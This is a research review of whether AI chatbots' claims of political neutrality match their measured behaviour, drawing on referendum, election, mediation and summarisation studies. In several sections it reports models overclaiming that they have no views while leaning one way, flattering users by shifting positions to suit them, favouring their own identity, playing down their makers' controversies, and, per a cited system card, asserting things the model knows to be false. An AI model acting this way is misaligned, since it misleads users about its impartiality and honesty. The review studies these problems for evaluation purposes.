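|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-mediator portrayals | AI characters claim neutrality, even with no text from after ChatGPT's release | Claims survive post-training, and may grow when the model plays an unfamiliar AI character | Similar claims, because the training text overlaps |
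| Developers' rules | Little effect, except through published copies of the rules | Claims follow the wording of the rules and change when it changes | Different claims where the rules differ |
| Government pressure | Little effect, except through text about the order | Stronger claims after July 2025 | Stronger claims from companies that want US federal contracts |
| Older chatbots | AI characters use stock disclaimers, but only with text from after ChatGPT's release | Disclaimers persist even where the rules discourage them | Similar wording, especially in models trained on another chatbot's answers |
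| Human professionals | Human and AI advisers both hold back their opinions | Models decline to share opinions more often than they deny having any | Similar reticence |
| Raters' preferences | No direct effect | Claims become more common as training on ratings goes on | Similar claims if the raters have similar tastes |

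## Do models claim more political neutrality than they show?

A chatbot's claim to be neutral could be true regardless of where the claim came from. To check it, researchers need to record the model's statements about its own impartiality and measure its behaviour on the same subjects. Dozens of studies have measured political slant, but very few also recorded such statements, and those few tested models that are now long out of date.

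### Early tests of ChatGPT and Gemini

The most direct comparison is still by Yuksel and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 languages. They start by observing that both chatbots "claim to provide accurate and unbiased information" and stress their political neutrality. They paraphrase the chatbots without providing transcripts, so a reader can't tell whether the chatbots said that they try to be neutral, that they are neutral or that they have no values. Motoki (2023) similarly reports that ChatGPT "assures that it is impartial". Joshua Yang, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told SWI swissinfo.ch that ChatGPT "said it was neutral and gave no answer" when asked to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

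To measure how models behave, Yuksel and colleagues used the Political Compass, a 62-statement online questionnaire that scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (liberal to authoritarian). ChatGPT and Gemini both came out moderately left-wing and liberal. ChatGPT averaged −3.2 on the economic scale and −3.5 on the social one, and Gemini averaged −4.4 on both. ChatGPT's answers depended heavily on the language of the question, with an economic score of −5.9 in Spanish but −1.5 in Czech. In Persian, ChatGPT did not stay left-wing and liberal but Gemini did, so the language alone probably doesn't turn a model conservative. Some of the variation may be chance, because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT would always repeat itself, whereas they asked Gemini each question seven times and took the most common answer.

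The Political Compass is a weak test of neutrality. It makes a model pick from fixed answers, which users rarely do, and small changes of wording can move the score. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also points out that nobody argues that the test's zero point is neutral. Yuksel and colleagues showed that the models' scores differ from 0 by more than chance would explain, but somebody who thinks the questionnaire puts the centre too far to the right could accept every score and still call ChatGPT neutral.

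Motoki's test compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with the answers it gave while impersonating supporters of each side. The ordinary answers mostly resembled those it gave as a Democrat. The comparison relies on ChatGPT's idea of a typical Democrat, which may be a caricature, but it doesn't depend on where a questionnaire's designers put the political center.

### A questionnaire and a ballot

More recent models also lean left on questionnaires, but their answers may be a poor guide to how they judge an actual proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models were significantly left of centre in 9 of 13 policy areas. The exceptions were security, foreign policy, ethics, and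 democracy and the media. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the government's short summary of each proposal. Gemini refused almost every question, which left eight models. The party most of these agreed with most was now either The Centre, a centrist party, or the centre-right Liberals. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, but on the referendums they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

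A model can therefore lean left in its answers to a questionnaire but not in its votes on real proposals, which makes it unsafe to say simply that the model leans left. Ruth's library levy is much more like a referendum than a questionnaire, so Carl can't conclude from a left-of-centre score that the chatbot will side with her.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models become cautious when a proposal is concrete. Suppose a left-wing party supports eight of ten proposals and a centrist party supports five. A model that accepts all ten agrees with the left-wing party eight times and with the centrist party five times. A model that rejects all ten agrees with the left-wing party twice and with the centrist party five times, so it looks centrist when it has only become more reluctant to change anything. Grok and Mistral behaved much like this, voting yes on 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals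 respectively and rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

The contrast between the two tests is less clear than it sounds. Smartvote's questions can be quite concrete, such as whether to introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and they allowed four answers, while the referendums allowed two. The government's summaries may also have pulled the models towards the government's view. DeepSeek agreed with the government's recommendation 89.1% of the time and with The Centre 88.4% of the time. Barmettler interprets this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but the two figures are too close to show which explanation is right.

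Models look less centrist when compared with parliamentary votes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that leading models were left-leaning or centrist when they predicted votes, with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties. The move to the centre may be specific to Switzerland or to referendums.

The Swiss test shows that newer models can also be sensitive to the language of a question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. In an earlier test based on a German voting-advice website, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found that the language of the question affected the political views the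 models expressed.

### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested several leading models on statements from the questionnaires that Danish candidates answer before elections. According to the University of Copenhagen, every model tested was at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

The researchers then built fictitious voters out of real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party to each. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice, though they should sometimes have recommended Venstre to voters built from a Venstre candidate's answers. A simple preference for the left wouldn't explain this pattern, since the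 Red–Green Alliance is on the far left while Liberal Alliance favours low taxes and free markets. The models may have treated a few parties as the standard examples of left, centre and right, and matched voters to those.

In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't just predicting the local winner. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

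That objection is reasonable if the figures are used to describe everyday advice. The question also didn't allow the balanced answer that OpenAI trains its models to give, so the result doesn't refute "I try to be balanced". But it is strong evidence against "I have no political preferences", because a model without preferences wouldn't choose one party 97% of the time when nobody had told it what to look for in a candidate.

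### What readers and writers find

Some researchers ask models ordinary questions instead of forced-choice ones and have people judge the answers. In the best-known study of this kind, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of political slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

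In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford's business school that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This agreement makes the result harder to attribute to Republican suspicion. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which they rated closest to neutral. The models from xAI, the maker of Grok, ranked second for perceived left-wing slant, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

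Readers' perceptions are a sensible measure of whether an answer will seem fair, but not of whether it is accurate. Hall warns that people may see a correct statement as slanted. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the company rankings may no longer hold.

Some evidence suggests that the leanings found in the Westwood study lasted a year. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) asked newer models questions designed for that study. The model behind ChatGPT answered almost every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Grok also used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. Schaul concludes that these leanings "can conflict with promises made by the companies".

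A Swedish study reached a more favourable conclusion about most models. Before the 2026 parliamentary election, researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues, and compared the resulting 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts. Grok was the exception and differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender. A model near the middle overall could still lean left on some issues and right on others.

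These tests give very different impressions of OpenAI's models, all from 2026:

| Test | What the model had to do | Result for GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Barmettler | Vote on 48 Swiss referendums | Voted with the winning side on 98% |
| *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | Answer prompts based on Reddit posts | Average approval of 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side |
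| Schaul | Answer questions on American politics | Almost only left-leaning arguments |
| Chalmers University of Technology | Write texts on Swedish issues | Mostly neutral and balanced |
| Bot Mutiny | Name one candidate in each midterm race | Picked the Democrat 97% of the time |

OpenAI released several versions during this period, which may explain some of the differences but not all of them, because the first two tests both used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's success in Switzerland may partly reflect a memory of the results, though the other models Barmettler could check did about as well on votes held after their release. If GPT-5.4 told a Swiss voter that it was politically moderate, the referendum results would support the claim, but an American conservative would have good reason to dispute it.

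### Different answers for different people

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, found that a model's slant often changes depending on who is asking. All the tests above treat it as fixed. Timoneda's study is probably the best test of recent models, because it registered the design in advance, imitated ordinary conversation and counted refusals as results instead of discarding them.

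Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In most, a scripted user revealed a political view over several messages of small talk. In the conversations about abortion, the user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two of the six models scored every answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that presented both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

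GPT took a position more than 90% of the time. Its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, 4.8 for strongly conservative users, and 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves. It therefore moved towards both kinds of user, but it agreed firmly with liberals and only moved to near the middle for conservatives.

Claude usually declined to take a position, but it took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Those positions were usually moderate, so it is hard to say which side gained from this. Grok also refused most questions. Its positions averaged close to the middle of the scale with strongly liberal users and close to 0 with strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma was the most consistent of the six models, refusing all 900 times.

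An average score would hide most of this. Suppose one chatbot's answers score 8 for liberals and 2 for conservatives, while another refuses to answer anyone and scores 5 each time. Both average 5. The first chatbot would tell Ruth that the levy is a good idea and Carl that it is a bad one, and each could think a neutral party agreed with them. Fisher and colleagues count leaning towards each user as one way to approximate neutrality, but GPT didn't lean equally far towards liberals and conservatives.

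Developers seem to have chosen the models' restraint on abortion, since all six models were able to adapt to the user's taste when the subject was pineapple on pizza. On climate change, four of them gave sceptics almost the same answer as everyone else. Gemma refused to answer sceptics about half the time, and Grok's answers moved towards the sceptics' view.

A claim of neutrality can also go out of date. Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026. When it answered, that version moved towards both liberals and conservatives, whereas Grok 4.3, tested in July, moved only towards conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.1 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.7, so a simple bias score would barely have shown the change.

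Timoneda's scores are imperfect. A human coder who checked 700 of them was within one point 78% of the time, and Claude's pattern rests on only 48 answers to strongly conservative users. The tests also used developer interfaces or local copies, so OpenAI's objection to the midterm study also applies here. But *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a separate study, supports the general finding in newer models. It reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna shifted their survey answers based on a user's stated ideology, and that no other fact about the user had nearly as much effect.

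### Telling a model to be neutral

An obvious remedy for a slanted model is to tell it to be neutral, and this worked fairly well in the Westwood study. Harrison reports that people then saw less slant in the models' answers and trusted them more.

It barely worked against another kind of favouritism. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on whether eight models, all since superseded, favoured themselves. In one, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT and asked it to rate a candidate for a marketing job. The average rating was 5.17 on a seven-point scale when the candidate's profile praised ChatGPT and was dismissive of Gemini, and 4.98 when it praised Gemini instead. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini slightly higher.

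Across twelve such experiments, which also covered security software and medical chatbots, the models' ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated six of them with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", the figure was 64.9%. The differences in rating were small, often under a quarter of a point, but could still determine which of two similar candidates scored higher.

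The contrast probably arises because a model can correct an unbalanced political answer by adding the missing side, whereas a rating of 5.17 doesn't look unfair on its own. The bias appears only in comparison with the rating of a near-identical candidate, which the model never sees. Much of the unequal treatment in Timoneda's study is similar, since a conservative who gets an answer can't know that a liberal got a refusal. If this is right, telling a model to be neutral will most reduce the bias that users can already see. The model may then sound more impartial without being much fairer in other ways, as the hypothesis about neutral-mediator portrayals predicts. Lehr and colleagues didn't ask the models whether they were neutral, so their experiments don't measure overclaiming.

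In a related pattern, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down controversies about their own makers. *Corporate Loyalty* suggests that developers could train models to disclose this conflict of interest. A chatbot that did so might still be biased, but it would no longer claim to have no stake.

### When does a slant become an overclaim?

Most of this evidence concerns political slant, and a slanted model overclaims neutrality only if it describes itself as more neutral than it is. There are several fair arguments against the charge that models overclaim.

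Many models refuse or hedge when a question is contested. A chatbot that declines to say whether abortion should be legal at least keeps its opinion out of that answer. But refusals can also be uneven. In the Swiss study, Gemini refused 98% of the German questions when it had only the short summary and 13% when it had the full text. A model may also show a leaning before it refuses. In Timoneda's experiment, DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its replies to the earlier small talk had already leaned towards the user's side.

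Whether a score counts as left of centre also depends on where the researcher puts the centre. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality isn't well defined, so political bias can't be either. This goes too far, since picking Democrats 97% of the time is a bias on almost any definition, but many results are less clear-cut. For example, Timoneda counted scores from 4 to 6 on abortion as neutral, which excluded GPT's usual score of 6.8, but a slightly wider range would have included it.

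The gap between claimed and actual neutrality is worse across borders. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and found that most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. Many Europeans would consider this reasonable, but a Russian official would see it as a slant. Models may also be poor judges of the political centre. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that they often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, so a model's assessment that its own answer is balanced is weak evidence that it is.

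A stated aim of balance is not an overclaim, since the aim can be real even if the model's answers are slanted. The aim is less believable if the same slant appears in repeated tests and the developer does nothing about it, and more believable if newer versions are less slanted.

Researchers have hardly compared models' own claims of political neutrality with their behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) sets out a general method for comparing the principles a model states with its choices in concrete situations. On political neutrality, the studies by Motoki and by Yuksel and colleagues come closest, but neither counted how often the chatbots made each kind of claim. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* compares ChatGPT's denial that it has political views with other researchers' findings of slant. Schaul and Timoneda compared recent models' behaviour with the companies' promises, not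 with the models' own claims.

Nobody appears to have published a rate of overclaiming for any model released in 2026, though Timoneda's transcripts may contain the data for one. Timoneda put refusals that state the model has no personal views in the same category as those that just set out both sides. If DeepSeek leaned towards a user's view of abortion and then said it had no view of its own, that was an overclaim, but nobody has counted how often this happened.

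## Are models impartial when they mediate or summarise other people's views?

A mediator's own opinions matter less than how it handles other people's. A chatbot that leans left on abortion could still fairly summarise what Ruth and Carl think about the library levy, and one with no measurable slant could leave out Carl's main point. Researchers have tested models as mediators, summarisers and judges of text. The AI did well in the best-known of these tests, but most of the others either found a bias or didn't look for one.

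### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK. A group usually had five members, who spent about 15 minutes on each question:

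1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used the predictions to choose which drafts to show the group.
4. The members ranked those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
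5. Each member privately criticised the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write revised statements.
6. The members ranked the revised statements, then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members never spoke to one another. The voting rule stops near-copies from splitting the vote.

People preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The researchers chose the human mediators at random, one from each of 75 groups, trained them to write group statements, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The human mediators' statements were about 20 words shorter on average, which lowered their ratings, but people still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after an adjustment for length. This is good evidence that the AI can beat motivated amateurs, but an experienced mediator might do better.

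The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. The outsiders thought the AI's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion, and Tessler and colleagues describe the AI's statements as more "unbiased". But the outsiders saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

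### How much weight did the minority get?

To measure fairness more directly, the researchers used a program to convert each opinion and statement into numbers and place it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. If the majority's opinions average 10 on this line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 7.1 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. In the experiments, the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave it a proportional weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement in this example to 6.4.

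Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it and the revision moves towards the minority's view. If each group's influence should be strictly proportional to its size, the revised statements gave minorities too much weight. But people preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time, so many members of the majority presumably didn't mind. The measurement is also rough, since a person's position on the line correlated only 0.64 with how strongly they said they agreed.

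The minority grew in 20% to 26% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, less often than the majority, which grew in 29% to 32%. Groups also became less divided after using the AI system, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. The AI may not be the only cause, because opinions also converged when the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

In a further test with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of prisoners, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Many models lean left, so steering by the AI could explain the first two shifts, but it would less easily explain the third. The researchers also checked whether people moved towards a position more often when the AI's statements leaned that way,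 and found no significant link. This is reassuring, though a mediator could also favour one side by giving it better arguments, which a single agree-to-disagree scale might not capture.

### Is agreement a neutral goal?

The system rewards statements that people will endorse, so agreement counts as success. Several critics object that this is a value choice. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe worries about what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" would produce. Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, saying that Habermas himself didn't think anyone should steer deliberation towards consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the design "narrows the realm of the political" and gives people a secondary role. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism to the wider enthusiasm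 for solving democracy's problems with technology in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*.

This matters if Carl objects to town libraries on principle. A mediator seeking agreement might get him and Ruth to endorse a statement that the town should spend its money carefully. Both would mean it, but the statement would hide their disagreement. Carl might prefer to leave the disagreement open and try to persuade more of his neighbours.

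The system's designers partly answer this in the original paper, where they point out that a group statement can include several views and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that the AI's statements should be proposals that people can reject. A statement like that would serve Carl well. But as long as the system selects statements by predicted endorsement, it will produce one like that only when it predicts that people will endorse it. The critics seem right that the goal isn't neutral. This is a serious objection to calling the system neutral, but a weaker one to using it, because human mediators have goals too and a group can decide whether it wants help reaching agreement.

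The 2026 paper also describes other ways the system could be unfair. Its designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence, but somebody has to decide how much they should have. The model that predicts people's rankings, which serve as their votes, may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English. The original system did not ensure that the drafts covered the full range of opinions. People could also misstate their views to influence the result in their favour. To catch some of the errors, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

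They are cautious about larger groups as well. A statement for 1,000 people might be bland or include opinions that nobody expressed, and it would be hard to check. One proposal is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, find common ground in each, and then combine the results ten at a time. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But suppose 100 residents share Carl's objection, one in each group. If every group's statement leaves out the objection, the final statement won't mention it, even though a tenth of the residents hold it.

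### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

Ordinary chatbots seem to neglect unusual opinions when they summarise large numbers of views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people rated a sample of the summaries, and the researchers used most of these ratings to train a small model that scored the other summaries from 0 to 1.

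The researchers measured how well the summaries represented minorities on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, using another 1,000 opinions on each. They first defined a minority as people who said their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented these people less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The second definition covered opinions that a program identified as unusual even among people who took the same side or discussed the same topic, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For opinions picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

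These gaps are small but fairly consistent across models. The scores come from a model whose judgements correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), though much better than those of general-purpose chatbots. Some people who thought they were in a minority expressed quite ordinary views, often with phrases like "I'm not sure". Their low scores may partly reflect vague writing, which is hard for anyone to summarise.

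The Habermas Machine could still have given minority views fair weight, because the two studies measured different things. Tessler and colleagues measured how far a statement leaned towards the smaller side, while the later study measured how well a summary represented each person's opinion, including the reasons for it. A statement such as "Most of us support the levy, but some of us worry about the cost" may give the levy's opponents the right weight but still represent Carl's opinion poorly, because it omits his reason for opposing the levy.

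Group size matters too, because a short summary can't include everybody, and one dissenter is a fifth of a group of five but a thousandth of a group of 1,000. The chatbots also summarised opinions without giving the people who wrote them a chance to object, whereas the Habermas Machine predicted each member's reaction to many drafts and then asked for criticism, which is when the minority's weight rose. The Habermas Machine also relied on a specially trained model, which outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer, larger general-purpose model that had only received instructions.

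Neither study ran both systems on the same opinions, so we can't tell which difference matters most. But the results suggest that people should be wary of assuming an ordinary chatbot will be as fair as a system designed for mediation. Ruth and Carl's case is different again because the chatbot heard only from Ruth.

### Who said it, and which side are they on?

To represent people fairly, a mediator has to judge what they say without being swayed by who they are. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested this with four models, all since superseded. The models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. The researchers named no source in one condition, and in the others they attributed the statement to a person, sometimes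 of a stated nationality, or to an AI.

When the statements had no named source, average agreement was usually above 90%. It fell in all four models when the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China". The largest drop was in DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese. Its agreement fell by about 6 percentage points overall and by 24 points on international politics. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the stated author was "a person", but 0% when the stated author was "a person from China". The stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China.

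The model seems to have judged whether the opinion suited its supposed author rather than whether the argument was good. The effect wasn't always negative, as DeepSeek's model agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person. A mediator often knows something about the people in a dispute. If Carl mentions that he used to be a banker, a model might evaluate his argument by what it expects bankers to think. Leaving out names and backgrounds is an easy precaution, although some disputes make no sense without them.

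Models can also label partisan text as neutral. For *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) collected more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese social network Weibo and asked GPT-3.5 to classify them as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. It labelled most of them neutral. When the researchers reviewed the results with subject experts, they changed many of these labels to pro-Russian. One "neutral" post was about a man who had left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee, which the experts thought was meant to stigmatise refugees.

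Four other models, also old now, classified most of the posts as neutral too. Rogers and Zhang suspected that safety training, which teaches models to avoid offensive answers, was making them less likely to label a post as taking a side. The models that had been more cautious in an earlier test did use the neutral label more often, but the differences were small. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame. The story about the refugee could fit that description, since its slant lies mainly in the decision to tell it.

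A mediator with this weakness could be unfair without favouring anyone. If a chatbot mistakes Ruth's description of the levy for a neutral one, it will reason carefully from a one-sided account. Models can also make the opposite mistake. Sakhawat and colleagues found models that called neutral news articles left-leaning.

### AI mediators in private disputes

Experiments on private disputes have mostly measured whether mediation helps, not whether it is impartial. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 Americans online to play a seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argue over a refund, their negative reviews of each other, and apologies. Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, 50 had an untrained human mediator, and 59 had none.

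The AI was better than the human mediators at calming people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while the human mediators made no significant difference. Another model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear. The AI also seemed better at helping the two sides get more in total when they cared about different things, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

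Hale and Gratch told the AI to be "neutral" but didn't test whether it favoured the buyer or the seller. They recorded how well each side did, but used the figures to compare the AI with human mediators. The experiment would have been an odd test of impartiality anyway, because the mediator and the buyer were both OpenAI models. Lehr and colleagues found that models tend to favour whatever is linked to their own identity, so a human seller might reasonably have worried that the mediator would favour the buyer.

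The AI also suggested trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one case, it proposed a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage. Such suggestions are probably useful, but each involves a judgement about what deal is reasonable. A mediator that makes more of them therefore has more chances to help one side, intentionally or not.

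In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied an earlier stage, in which a mediator talks privately with one person to prepare them for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students imagined a conflict with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty prepared with an AI based on GPT-4o and 18 with a professional human mediator, for about ten minutes each. The two groups then gave broadly similar ratings of their trust in the mediator, their confidence and how prepared they felt.

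About 37% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus think the AI may have made people more entrenched. They then told the AI to affirm less and challenge vague answers, and in a second study with 22 students the share of affirming messages fell to 17%.

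This experiment couldn't test impartiality because the roommates were fictional and the AI talked to only one side. But Bergen and Kraus want to offer the system to every party in a dispute at once. If it affirmed Ruth and Carl equally often, it would pass a simple test of equal treatment, but it might still make both of them less willing to compromise.

### Do people trust an AI because it seems to have no interests?

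There is little evidence that people trust AI mediators because AI has nothing to gain, and some people are put off by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Tessler and colleagues also warn that distrust of algorithms could make people doubt the impartiality of the Habermas Machine's statements.

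People who used the system were more positive. They knew an algorithm had written the statements, yet they usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view. But they had agreed to join a paid study with nothing at stake, so they may have been unusually open to AI mediation. Tessler and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people may be more candid with an AI because it won't judge them. This is close to trusting it for having no interests.

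Bergen and Kraus measured trust on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. It rose by almost the same amount with the AI (from 2.80 to 3.47) as with the human mediators (from 3.09 to 3.73). If people trusted the AI because it had no interests of its own, we might expect its increase to be larger. But the researchers had told the AI not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, so the students may not have been thinking about whether it had interests.

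The less flattering version of the AI raised trust by only 0.41 points, which wasn't statistically significant. With so few students, the difference between the versions could be due to chance. But we would expect such a difference if people mistake agreement for impartiality, as they did in the experiments that Enríquez and colleagues cite.

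## How can a model's claim of impartiality be checked?

Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a chatbot is impartial. A better check compares what the model says about itself with how it treats the two sides of an issue:

1. Collect the model's neutrality claims, using varied questions and roles.
2. Grade each claim as an aim ("I try to be balanced"), an achievement ("I am neutral") or an absence of values.
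3. Measure the model's conduct on the same topics with paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in the political side they concern.
4. Compare the claims with the conduct.

Researchers should decide before testing a model how much slant would make its claim of impartiality too strong. Otherwise they can choose a threshold afterwards that gives the answer they want.

### Collecting and grading the claims

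A researcher should ask about neutrality in several ways, for instance whether the model has political views, or why it is biased against conservatives. Asking only "Are you neutral?" will mostly show how the model responds to a leading question. The researcher should also give the model tasks, because it may describe itself without being asked. It could advise Ruth on the library levy, mediate between her and Carl, or summarise 100 residents' letters about the levy. The researcher should try several wordings of each question and start a new conversation each time.

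Some of these conversations should include instructions a business might write, such as telling the model to introduce itself as a neutral third party. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this model follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. If the model claims to be neutral only under such instructions, the claim is weak evidence of its own habits, but Ruth and Carl would still hear it.

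Two people should then grade the claims separately, without seeing how the model behaved. If an answer makes several claims, they should record the strongest, because it is the most likely to mislead. Ruth's chatbot said it "merely weighs everyone's interests". This claim belongs with the absences, because "merely" implies that the chatbot added nothing.

### Measuring conduct in the same roles

A model that advises fairly may still mediate badly, so each role needs its own paired prompts. For advice, a supporter and an opponent of the levy can ask the same question. For mediation, the researcher can run the dispute twice, with Ruth and Carl swapping positions, so that a preference for the better writer isn't mistaken for a preference for the levy. For summaries, the researcher can give the model 60 letters in favour and 40 against, then the reverse.

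Summaries are hard to score for impartiality. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of models as go-betweens for political information, found that the models' summaries scored close to the maximum but flattened the parties' language. Parties whose style was furthest from the models' own neutral tone were affected most. Results for Germany's far-right AfD improved most when the researchers removed the party labels, so the models were partly reacting to the name. A summary of Carl's letter could likewise state his position accurately but leave out the anger that made him write.

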